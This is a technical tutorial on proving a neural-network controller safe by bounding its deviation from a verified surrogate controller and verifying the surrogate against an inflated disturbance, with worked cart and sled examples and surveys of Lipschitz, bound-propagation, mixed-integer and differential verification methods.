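# Transferring a surrogate controller's safety proof to the neural network through margins and inflated disturbances

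## Why a proof about the surrogate is not yet a proof about the network

A control system consists of a plant, the physical system being controlled, and a controller, which picks the next action from the plant's current state. In many recent systems the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and error against a numerical reward. Such networks can steer very well in tests, but a test covers only the situations somebody tried. Where a failure could hurt people, engineers would like a proof that the system never enters a dangerous state, but finding one for a network in a feedback loop often takes too much computation. A common workaround is to build a surrogate, a simpler controller that imitates the network, and prove that the surrogate is safe. This proof does not yet cover the network, which is what runs on the machine, because the network may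 act differently at some state where the proof relied on the surrogate's action.

### The closed loop and the sets that describe it

At each time step, the plant has a state x (a list of numbers such as positions and speeds), the controller computes a control input u from x, and the plant moves to the next state x⁺ = F(x, u, w). The disturbance w is anything else that affects the plant, such as wind, and the designer usually knows only a set W that contains it. Using the network f as the controller gives the closed loop x⁺ = F(x, f(x), w), where each control input helps determine the next state the network receives. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines these systems the same way, but without the disturbance.

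A cart at position x runs on a rail that ends one metre either side of the centre, x = 0. At each step the controller shifts the cart by u and a gust shifts it by w, where |w| ≤ 0.3 metres, so its next position is F(x, u, w) = x + u + w. With the controller u = −0.75x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.25x + w. The safe set, the states the designer permits, is |x| ≤ 1. The reachable set at step k contains every state the system can be in after k steps. For example, if the cart starts anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.8 and there is no gust, the reachable set one step later is |x| ≤ 0.2. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, call a controller safe up to a horizon of n steps when every state it can reach in those steps lies in the safe set.

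A system that is in the safe set now may still leave it later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already too fast to brake in time; the action that caused the crash came many steps before it. Proofs that cover all future time therefore use an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once it starts inside. The set is robust invariant if this holds for every allowed disturbance. On the rail, |x| ≤ 0.4 is robust invariant, because 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) explains that an invariant set inside the safe set is a safety certificate. Checking it takes only one step of the dynamics.

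Most of the calculations use two operations on sets. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B enlarges A by adding every element of B to every element of A, so [−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.3, 0.3] = [−1.3, 1.3]. The Pontryagin difference A ⊖ B shrinks A to the points that stay in A whichever element of B is added to them, so [−1, 1] ⊖ [−0.3, 0.3] = [−0.7, 0.7]. On the rail, the controller must aim the cart within this smaller interval so that no gust can push it off the end. When B is wider than A, the difference is empty, and the controller cannot guarantee that the cart stays on the rail wherever it aims.

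A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input, so the controller −0.75x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.75. A controller that switches abruptly from full left to full right has no finite Lipschitz constant. Decision trees have similar jumps in their output, so they need separate treatment.

### Why engineers verify a copy

Even a single pass through a network is hard to analyse. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output the larger of their input and zero), deciding whether some input in a given polyhedron produces an output in another is NP-complete. The problem is worse in closed loop, where Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the loop reaches a given set of states, even when the plant merely copies the control input into the new state. Their network has three inputs and three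 outputs, and each pass performs one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer. The loop therefore runs a whole program and reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) contains a similar result for stability, with a linear plant.

Practical tools enclose the reachable set at each step in a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If none of these shapes touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist only of extra states that the controller can't reach. These extra states also become part of the starting set for the next step. Current verifiers reduce the excess by splitting the problem into small regions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues,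 2026) describes one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, which bounds a network between linear functions on tens of thousands of regions in parallel. Direct verification is therefore a serious competitor to using a surrogate, though a run can still run out of time without an answer.

To distil a surrogate, an engineer records the network's actions at many states and fits a simpler model to the records. This model is often a decision tree, which compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf with a fixed action. Because the action is constant within a leaf, the verifier only has to analyse the plant there. This makes verification easier in practice, though not in the worst case. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues showed in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that safety over unlimited time is undecidable for trees too. But they verified a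 tree that imitates a quadrotor's network from the full set of starting states in minutes (6.5 in their text, 84 seconds in their table of averages), whereas earlier verification of the network itself required splitting the starting set into 16 pieces and took between 10 and 59 minutes for each.

One could install the tree and discard the network. Sometimes that is the right choice, but the simpler controller may perform worse or need to be large. On the simulated runner half-cheetah, one regression tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, while its network scored 4,189. Another option is to make the copy exact. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a ReLU network with discrete actions into an equivalent tree whose branches test weighted sums of the inputs. They verify the tree and run the network, and because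 the two are equivalent, the proof holds for both. Verification became 21 times faster on one benchmark and twice as fast on another. For approximate copies, they say that finding a good way to measure approximation quality is an open problem.

### VIPER and what its theorems were about

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which made this approach popular, is the source of the half-cheetah tree. Its algorithm, VIPER, runs the current tree as the controller, records the action the network would have taken at each state visited, adds these actions to a data set and fits a new tree. It samples states in proportion to how much reward the worst available action would lose there, so that the tree is accurate where mistakes would lose the most reward. For a tree that plays Atari Pong, computing how far a state can move before the action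 changes took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a network, Reluplex, a verifier of that period, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four such states and reached its one-hour limit on the fifth.

Bastani and colleagues' best-known example is cart-pole, a benchmark in which a moving cart balances a pole. Using a degree-5 polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved that a tree with three nodes keeps the cart-pole stable from every state in which all four variables are at most 0.03 in absolute value. They extracted this tree from a classical controller, an iterative linear quadratic regulator, because the neural network they had trained was not stable, and neither was the tree they extracted from it. Both the network and its tree earned a perfect reward, because the reward depended only on the pole staying up. For a cart-pole tree extracted from a network, they did prove a safety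 property, over ten time steps and with linearised physics.

In a second experiment, on a toy version of Pong, the network and its 31-node tree both scored the maximum in 50 test games. But the solver found that the tree could lose. If the ball starts near one side, the paddle jitters back and forth and can miss it. The network did not have this flaw, but Bastani and colleagues say they could not tell whether it had others. They fixed the tree by adding one node and proved that the fixed version never loses. Neither the counterexample nor the proof shows whether the network can lose.

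Tree verification has since advanced considerably, and König and colleagues verified cart-pole trees for a mean of at least 92.7 steps. They trained those trees directly and intend them to be deployed as the controllers, so they don't need to transfer a proof to a network. Their results are still evidence against trusting a network because it scores as well as its verified copy. None of their cart-pole trees with near-maximal reward passed verification for the full 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27.

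### Agreement is not safety

A surrogate's quality is usually reported as its fidelity, the share of sampled states on which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. An example with the cart on its rail in still air shows that high fidelity can guarantee very little. Let the surrogate be g(x) = −0.75x. Its closed loop is x⁺ = 0.25x, which maps the safe set |x| ≤ 1 into |x| ≤ 0.25 and so proves the surrogate safe. Let the network f output the same action as g, except where |x| < 0.001, where it adds 2 to that action.

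The two controllers agree on 99.9% of the rail, but the network fails from every starting position. Under the surrogate, every trajectory provably converges to the centre, and the small patch around the centre is the one place where the network disagrees. Each step divides the cart's distance from the centre by four, so after at most five steps the cart is within 1/1024 of a metre of the centre, inside the patch, and the network's next action throws it to about x = 2.

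The counterexample also works without a jump at the edge of the patch. Four ReLU units can build the same plateau with steep ramps between 0.001 and 0.00101, and a cart that starts at x = 1 still ends up near 2. The ramps have a slope of about 200,000, which suggests that a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant would exclude this counterexample.

An engineer who sampled states along the surrogate's runs would notice the patch quickly, since those runs gather at the centre. Moving the patch to the interval from 0.7 to 0.7001 makes it much harder to find. The network then fails only when the cart starts in that interval. There is about a 37% chance that 20,000 positions drawn uniformly from the rail would all miss it, in which case measured fidelity would be 100%.

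Low fidelity can be harmless. If the network's action is g(x) + 0.01 everywhere, the two controllers never agree, yet the cart stays within 0.26 metres of the centre after the first step. Safety depends on how large the disagreement is and where it pushes the plant. Bastani and colleagues made a related point about reward. In their example, the best policy walks left along a line of states and turns off at one of them to collect a reward of T, where T is also the number of time steps. A policy that always walks left differs from it only at that state but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere and earns nearly T. VIPER's weighting of states addresses this problem, but it improves an average and does not bound the worst disagreement.

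Current work still has this gap. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks of a simulated drone team into trees with 97.9% fidelity on held-out states. A model checker put the trees' collision probability at 0.3%, under a threshold of 1%. They then ran simulations of the networks, and the results differed from the verified figures by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is decent evidence about typical flights but not a proof, and they present it as empirical validation. Their model does let each leaf's action occasionally go wrong at random, but they do not claim that this is conservative, and the networks' disagreements with the trees may instead cluster in the few states where a wrong move causes a collision.

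### Bound, verify, conclude

The remedy starts from an identity. At any state the network's action equals the surrogate's action plus the deviation, f(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)). The network's closed loop is therefore the surrogate's closed loop with one more thing pushing on it. The plan has three steps:

1. Bound the deviation: find a number ε that the size of f(x) − g(x) never exceeds on the states that matter.
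2. Verify the surrogate with room to spare, so that it stays safe even if something alters each of its actions by up to ε. The slack in the proof that makes this possible is the margin.
3. Conclude that the network is safe, because its deviation is one of the alterations that the proof already allowed for.

The plan gives sensible results for the cart. With the constant offset, ε is 0.01, and the surrogate has ample margin for an error that small. With the hidden patch, ε is 2 however narrow the patch is, and no proof can guarantee safety against a push of that size in either direction on a rail two metres long.

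A one-dimensional system shows the arithmetic of each step. The plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, so without control the state grows by a fifth at every step. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The surrogate is u = −0.7x, which gives the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w. The network f can be any controller for the same plant, and the designer knows only a deviation bound, |f(x) + 0.7x| ≤ ε for every x in the safe set. With the network controlling the plant, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + (f(x) + 0.7x) + w.

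## Bounding how far the network departs from the surrogate

In the example with the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, the surrogate is g(x) = −0.7x, so the term f(x) + 0.7x is the deviation f(x) − g(x). To treat it as a disturbance, the designer needs a deviation bound ε such that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S,

where S is a stated set of states. The best possible ε is the largest deviation anywhere in S, and any larger number is also valid. If the plant has several control inputs, the bars stand for a norm, such as the size of the largest component.

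### The worst case and the average

Training usually minimises the mean squared error, the average of the squared deviation over the sampled states. A small average barely limits the largest deviation. On the cart's rail, where the surrogate is −0.75x, the hidden patch from 0.7 to 0.7001 covers one part in 20,000 of the safe set. The worst deviation is 2 metres, but the mean squared error is only 4/20,000 = 0.0002.

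Limiting how fast the deviation can change helps bound it, but helps less as the number of state variables grows. Suppose the states fill a cube of side 2, and the deviation is zero except for one spike of height 1 whose sides have a slope of 10. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the spike covers a cube of side 0.2. With one state variable, the mean squared error is 0.033, which a test would reveal. With six, the spike covers a millionth of the larger cube and the mean squared error is about 0.00000004. A test on 100,000 states drawn uniformly would miss the spike about 90% of the time.

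Trained controllers show a similar gap. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to imitate a model predictive controller (MPC), which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem over the plant's predicted future. The network replaces the MPC because the optimisation is often too slow to run at every step. Safety can be proved for the MPC, so it serves as the surrogate here, even though the network is the copy. The size of the deviation is the same whichever controller came first. The network for balancing a pendulum had an R² of 0.985 on validation data, meaning it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the MPC's actions. Its largest error on the training data was 3.231, an outlier equal to about a third of the greatest torque that gravity exerts on that pendulum.

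### Which states the bound must cover

The bound on the network's deviation from the surrogate must cover the states the cart can reach under the network, not only those it can reach under the surrogate. With gusts of up to 0.3 metres, the surrogate −0.75x keeps a cart that starts within |x| ≤ 0.4 inside that interval. Suppose the network adds 0.02 to the surrogate's action inside the interval and pushes the cart two metres to the right from anywhere outside it. The deviation is then 0.02 at every state the surrogate can reach from inside the interval. But under the network, a cart at 0.4 that meets a full gust to the right moves to 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.42, and at the next step the network pushes it off the rail.

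S must therefore contain the states that the network's own closed loop visits. Computing those states is the hard problem the surrogate was meant to avoid, so the designer argues by induction instead. They pick a set S, bound the deviation by ε on all of it, and show that the surrogate stays in S even when each action is off by up to ε. While the network's state is in S, the bound applies, so the next state is also in S. For the cart, |x| ≤ 0.43 would work if the deviation were at most 0.02 on the whole interval, since 0.25 × 0.43 + 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.4275 < 0.43.

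A smaller S usually allows a smaller ε. Alsmeier and colleagues trained a second network, with extra training terms described below, whose largest error on the training data was 1.823. In a simulated swing-up of the pendulum, it differed from the MPC by at most 0.649. They suggest restricting the bound to states that the closed loop can reach. A certificate that uses this restriction needs an inductive proof, because one simulated run covers only one path.

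A single ε also doesn't show where in S the deviation is large. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) points out that an error above the tolerated size does harm only if it occurs at an unfavourable state. That is unlikely in practice, but the bound alone can't exclude it. A designer who needs more detail can divide S into regions and bound the deviation in each.

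### From samples to every state

Samples can produce a bound for all of S if neither controller can change much between them. Suppose an engineer has computed both actions at finitely many states, and every state in S lies within a distance δ of one of them. Let ε_D be the largest deviation at the samples, and let L_f and L_g be the Lipschitz constants of the network and the surrogate. For any state x with a nearby sample xᵢ,

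f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f(xᵢ)] + [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)] + [g(xᵢ) − g(x)].

The first bracket has size at most L_f δ, the second at most ε_D and the third at most L_g δ. The largest deviation therefore satisfies

ε ≤ ε_D + (L_f + L_g)δ.

Alsmeier and colleagues prove this bound and use it to calculate the data spacing needed for a target ε, which is δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_f + L_g). The argument requires L_f and L_g to be finite. They have to assume this for a general nonlinear MPC. The condition fails for a decision tree, which needs a separate bound on each leaf. Random samples that leave gaps can at best support a bound that holds with a stated probability.

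The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension n. Suppose L_f + L_g = 10 and the safety proof allows an error of up to ε_D + 0.1. Then δ = 0.01. If distance again means the largest coordinate difference, each sample covers a cube of side 0.02, so covering a cube of side 2 takes 100 samples along each axis, or 100ⁿ in total.

| State variables | Samples | Time at a million samples per second |
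|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 8 | 10,000 trillion | 317 years |

With Euclidean distance, the corners of each small cube lie further from its centre, so the same kind of grid needs 216 times as many samples in six dimensions.

A constant of 10 is also optimistic. The pendulum network's Lipschitz constant is 384, even though the network has only two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons. Its training set was a grid of 350 points, with angles from −2π to 2π and angular velocities from −1 to 1. If the points were equally spaced in both directions, some states would lie about 0.19 from the nearest sample, and L_f δ alone would be about 73. That is more than seven times gravity's greatest torque, so the bound would be useless. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 185 million grid points, each requiring its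 own MPC optimisation.

Alsmeier and colleagues reduced the network's constant to 208 by penalising large weights and training the network to match the slope of the MPC as well as its actions. Even with this constant, the bound would require about 54 million points. They acknowledge that the bound is conservative and present it as guidance for designing the training set.

Part of the waste comes from adding L_f and L_g. The bound only needs the Lipschitz constant of the difference f − g, which can be close to zero even when both controllers are steep. If f(x) = g(x) + 0.01 everywhere, that constant is zero and one sample is enough to bound the difference. For ReLU networks, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* shows how to compute the constant exactly, using the mixed-integer methods described below.

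Another way to save samples is to cover a small region at a time. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) fits a new polynomial surrogate at every control step, on a box around the states the plant may then occupy. It divides the box into cells and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre of each cell. The polynomial is no steeper than the network, so the same constant L bounds the steepness of both. If the box has width h along one of its m dimensions, an allowance of η for the gaps between samples requires Lh√m/η cells along that dimension, rounded up.

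For a plant with two state variables and a ReLU network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, setting the allowance for gaps to 0.001 gave a deviation bound of 0.0009995. Nearly all of that bound came from the allowance, because the two controllers almost coincided at the cell centres. The 35-step proof took 3,184 seconds, while Sherlock, a tool that handles only ReLU networks, took 41 seconds on the same problem. The sampling method is more general and also verified a network that mixed ReLU and tanh neurons, but it failed on some of the tanh networks, mainly because the deviation bound was too large.

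### Finding the network's Lipschitz constant

The simplest bound on L_f multiplies the layers' constants together. A layer with weight matrix W stretches any difference between two inputs by at most the norm ‖W‖. ReLU and tanh neurons don't stretch it further, and sigmoid neurons shrink it to a quarter or less. The product is a valid bound and takes little computation, but it treats every layer as if it stretched the same difference by its maximum amount.

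The product of the layers' norms can far exceed a network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the resulting ReLU outputs by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but the true constant is 1. With ten layers alternating in this way, the product is 10 billion and the true constant is still 1.

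LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, avoids much of this by keeping track of what each neuron can do. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The input to neuron i changes by Δzᵢ and its output by Δyᵢ. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the property that LipSDP relies on, which is that the neuron's slope stays within fixed limits. For ReLU and tanh these limits are 0 and 1, so Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, input weights W₀ and output weights W₁, the method looks for the smallest L and some non-negative multipliers λᵢ such that

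L²|Δx|² − |W₁Δy|² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ), with Δz = W₀Δx,

for all Δx and Δy. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so the output changes by at most L|Δx|. The inequality amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which makes this a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem with reliable solvers. On the two-layer example it finds the exact answer, 1.

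According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the least conservative bounds of any method with polynomial running time, but it scales badly to deep and wide networks. Later versions split its semidefinite program into smaller ones or, as in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), exploit the zeros in its matrices. These versions are still much slower than multiplying norms.

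Local bounds use the fact that a network may be steep in one region and flat in another. Huang and colleagues pass a box of states through the network layer by layer and record the range of each neuron's input. If a ReLU neuron is off throughout the box, they delete its row from the weight matrix before taking the norm. If a sigmoid neuron stays on a flat part of its curve, they use the smaller slope of that part. They still multiply the layers' constants, so the bound can be loose, but it tightens as the boxes shrink and more neurons stay in one state throughout each box.

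Estimating L_f from finite differences means evaluating the network at many pairs of states and taking the steepest slope. The estimate is never too high, but it can be too low because the steepest pair may not be among those tested. The covering formula needs a value no lower than the true L_f. Suppose an engineer samples the network at 200 points on the cart's rail, at −0.995, −0.985 and so on up to 0.995, so that δ = 0.005. The patch from 0.7 to 0.7001 falls between two samples. Every measured slope has size 0.75 and every measured deviation is zero, so the formula returns 1.5 × 0.005 = 0.0075, although the deviation reaches 2. If the patch has ramps with a slope of 200,000, as in the earlier example, the true constant gives a bound of about 1,000, which is correct but too large to be useful.

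### Bounding the difference without samples

A verifier can also treat f(x) − g(x) as a single function and compute bounds on its values over a region. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number in the calculation with a range. A layer with weights W and biases b turns a range with centre μ and half-width r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint of the range with zero.

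Subtracting the two controllers' output intervals gives a loose bound on their difference because it ignores that both controllers receive the same state. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives the example of f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x for x between −1 and 1. The ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1], although the actual difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1].

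Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by enclosing each quantity between two linear functions of x. For 2.1x − 2x it gives the exact answer. It loses accuracy at a ReLU whose input can have either sign, because it has to enclose a bent line between straight ones. With a ReLU on each controller, the difference max(0, 2.1x) − max(0, 2x) lies between 0 and 0.1, but intervals give [−2, 2.1] and the best linear bounds give [−1, 1.05]. Splitting the region at x = 0 makes the linear bounds exact, because each ReLU is linear on either side.

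Branch and bound automates this splitting. When the bounds on a region are inconclusive, the verifier divides the region or fixes a neuron as on or off, then bounds each part again. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that fixing a neuron may not help by itself, because ordinary propagation bounds each neuron independently and can't pass the new condition on to the others. In α,β-CROWN, the β multipliers bring these conditions into the bound, while the α parameters adjust the slopes of the lines at each ReLU.

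The α,β-CROWN verifier accepts any function built from the elementary operations it supports, as Li and colleagues describe, so an engineer can give it f(x) − g(x), where g is a polynomial or a second network. It can also search for the largest value of this difference and report a certified bound on it. Splitting, much like sampling, becomes harder as the number of state variables grows, but the verifier splits only where the current bounds are inconclusive. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes.

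Better bounds reduce the need to split. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a bound that without splitting beat β-CROWN and another branch-and-bound verifier that had 150 seconds per problem. The comparison used robustness problems, which concern perturbations of a given input. A deviation bound has to cover all of S, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

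Bounding the deviation has a large advantage over verifying the network in closed loop because it involves only one pass through each controller. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, measured how errors build up in networks with six layers of ten neurons, controlling a linear plant with four state variables. After one pass, the exact range of the network's output had an average width of 22.8. Interval bounds gave 130.3, plain linear bounds 51.6 and linear bounds with optimised slopes 36.5. They then followed the closed loop for four steps, which is like analysing a much deeper network. The relaxed problem, in which each neuron's on-off switch may take fractional values, overshot the true answer by an average of 8,302 per cent with the optimised linear bounds and by more than two million per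 cent with interval bounds.

### Exact answers from mixed-integer programs

For ReLU networks, a solver can find the largest deviation exactly. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y = max(0, z) is the only solution of

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s equal to 0 or 1.

If s = 1, the constraints force y = z, and if s = 0, they force y = 0. Writing these constraints for every neuron turns the network into a set of linear inequalities with one on-off variable per neuron. The engineer encodes the surrogate the same way, gives both the same state x and uses the solver to maximise |f(x) − g(x)|. The solver returns a certified ε and the state where the deviation reaches it.

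Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this to a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. They designed an MPC that tolerates any change of up to 0.1 in its control input and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The network deviated from the MPC by at most 0.073, which is within the tolerance, so the MPC's guarantees carry over to the network. The largest difference between a second, more compact controller and another MPC was 0.24, almost a quarter of the actuator's range, and occurred at zero current and 6.79 volts. That MPC had no built-in tolerance, so they needed a different and generally harder stability test, which the controller passed.

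The computation required rises steeply with network size. Sosnin and Tsay tried to compute the worst deviation between an MPC and networks of just 60 neurons, allowing an hour per problem on a server using up to 32 threads. They solved 63 to 73 of 100 problems for networks with six layers of ten neurons, and 19 to 25 of 100 for networks with a single layer of 60, depending on how they obtained the limits l and u.

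These results may be too pessimistic for a simpler surrogate. Sosnin and Tsay attribute much of the difficulty to the MPC, whose optimisation problem over nine future steps must also be encoded in the program. When they left the MPC out and computed how far the single-layer networks could steer the plant in four steps, they solved all 100 problems. A linear surrogate adds no on-off variables, and a small decision tree adds few.

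The method is exact only if linear inequalities and binary variables can describe both controllers. They can describe ReLU networks, piecewise linear functions and the MPCs that Schwan and colleagues study, but not tanh networks or nonlinear polynomials. A semidefinite program, like the one behind LipSDP, can bound the difference between a network and some MPCs without using binary variables, but the bound is looser. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) gives such a program, along with a version that starts from a fixed network and designs the MPC that minimises the bound.

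### Comparing two networks in lock-step

If the surrogate is itself a network with the same layout, for example a pruned or rounded copy, a verifier can follow the difference between them from layer to layer. Let y and y′ be the outputs of matching layers, and W and W′ the weights that come next. Leaving out the biases, the difference entering the next layer is

W′y′ − Wy = W′(y′ − y) + (W′ − W)y.

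The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference due to the changed weights. If the networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a simple form of this idea for pruned image classifiers. It bounds the deviation each layer adds by the norm of the weight change times the largest possible activation, and combines these bounds into a deviation bound τ for the whole network. The original network's classification is then safe wherever the pruned network's certified lead over the other classes exceeds 2τ, since two competing scores can each move by τ. The calculation needs no search, but its reliance on norms can make it loose for the same reasons as the product bound on L_f.

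Differential verification tracks the difference neuron by neuron. In the example with max(0, 2.1x) and max(0, 2x), the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1, and the verifier doesn't have to split anything. Paulsen and colleagues' tool ReluDiff uses this method and splits the input region when its first bound is too loose. As a check, they compared a network with an identical copy, and ReluDiff proved the two equal in under a second. ReluVal and DeepPoly analyse one network at a time. On the combined network, ReluVal ran out of time after several hours and DeepPoly could not prove equality.

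ReluDiff and two other tools were given 30 minutes to prove each of 842 bounds on how much the outputs of 49 networks changed when their weights were rounded from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413. The benchmarks included ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, where the task was to prove that each score changed by less than 0.05. On one group of 42 such problems, ReluDiff took less than 50 seconds in total, while ReluVal took more than six hours. ReluDiff did worse on a digit-recognition network of 4,096 neurons, proving only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could vary slightly.

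*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) improved the method by enclosing the difference in a zonotope, a set made of a centre plus several line segments. Because this zonotope shares line segments with those for the two networks, the verifier keeps more of the relationship between them. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, proved 150 bounds on pruned collision-avoidance networks, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, and had a median speedup of about 15 times on problems that both solved. On pruned digit-recognition networks, VeryDiff proved 352 bounds and α,β-CROWN proved 175. But α,β-CROWN found more inputs where the bound fails on those networks, 110 compared with 62, so an engineer who suspects that a proposed ε is too small may do well to run it first.

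*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extended the technique to global robustness, which concerns how much one network's output can change between any two nearby inputs. A numerical bound on this change could replace L_f δ in the covering formula.

Many controllers score each action in a fixed list and choose the one with the best score. Two networks can compute nearly equal scores and still choose different actions when the top two scores are close. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks does not help prove that they always choose the same action, and they argue that this limitation applies to every differential method. Tracking the difference does help prove the weaker property that the networks agree wherever the first one is sufficiently confident.

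Lock-step tools also require the two networks to have the same number of layers, and their advantage shrinks as the networks' weights grow apart. A decision tree or a polynomial has no neurons to match with the network's, so engineers must use the general methods for f − g. The lock-step tools work best when the surrogate is a lightly pruned or rounded copy of the network. Such a copy may be almost as hard to verify in closed loop as the network itself, which would remove much of the reason for using a surrogate.

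## Verifying the surrogate against an inflated disturbance

Once the designer has a deviation bound ε, they verify that the surrogate remains safe despite deviations of up to that size. This requires expressing the difference between two actions as a disturbance to the plant, then showing that a proof that holds under all such disturbances also applies to the network.

### From deviation to disturbance

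At a state x with disturbance w, the surrogate would move the plant to F(x, g(x), w), but the network moves it to F(x, f(x), w). The network's next state is therefore the surrogate's next state plus an extra term:

F(x, f(x), w) = F(x, g(x), w) + r, where r = F(x, f(x), w) − F(x, g(x), w).

The two parts of r differ only in the control input. Let L_u be the plant's Lipschitz constant in the input, which is the furthest the next state can move per unit change in u, for any x in S and w in W. Then

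|r| ≤ L_u |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ L_u ε.

The network's closed loop is the surrogate's closed loop with an extra disturbance of size at most L_u ε. The engineer doesn't need to know which value occurs at which state, because the verification allows every value up to that size at every step. If the plant adds w to its next state, the inflated disturbance set is W ⊕ {r : |r| ≤ L_u ε}. In the example x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, L_u is 1 and the bound on |w| grows from 0.1 to 0.1 + ε.

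For a linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, the extra term is exactly B(f(x) − g(x)). *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* writes the network's closed loop in this form. If E is the set of all deviations of size at most ε, the extra term lies in BE, the set of vectors Be with e in E. This set can be much smaller than a ball of radius L_u ε, because most plants have fewer control inputs than state variables.

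Consider a sled on a frictionless track, with position p and speed v. Its engine sets an acceleration u and holds it for one second, so p⁺ = p + v + u/2 and v⁺ = v + u. With ε = 0.1, BE is the line segment from (−0.05, −0.1) to (0.05, 0.1), which has no area. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the ball is a square of side 0.2. It includes disturbances that move the sled 0.1 metres forwards while slowing it down, which no error in the acceleration can do. With shorter time steps, the ball overstates the position error by a larger factor. With steps of 0.1 seconds, an acceleration error of ε moves the sled by at most 0.005ε in one step, but the ball allows 0.1ε.

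For a nonlinear plant, the engineer can avoid L_u by verifying the system x⁺ = F(x, g(x) + e, w) for every e with |e| ≤ ε. This is more precise than adding a ball to the next state, but the verifier must support disturbances that enter through the control input.

A network may also output actions beyond the actuators' limits. If the hardware clips each control input to a fixed range, and the surrogate's actions already stay within that range, clipping never moves the network's action further from the surrogate's, so the bound ε remains valid.

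### The transfer theorem

Suppose a set S satisfies three conditions:

1. S lies inside the safe set.
2. For every x in S, every w in W and every e with |e| ≤ ε, the state F(x, g(x) + e, w) is in S.
3. |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S.

Then the network, started anywhere in S, keeps the plant in S forever, and so keeps it safe.

Condition 2 means that S is robust invariant for the surrogate under the inflated disturbance. An engineer who works with additive disturbances can instead show that F(x, g(x), w) + r is in S whenever |r| ≤ L_u ε, which implies condition 2.

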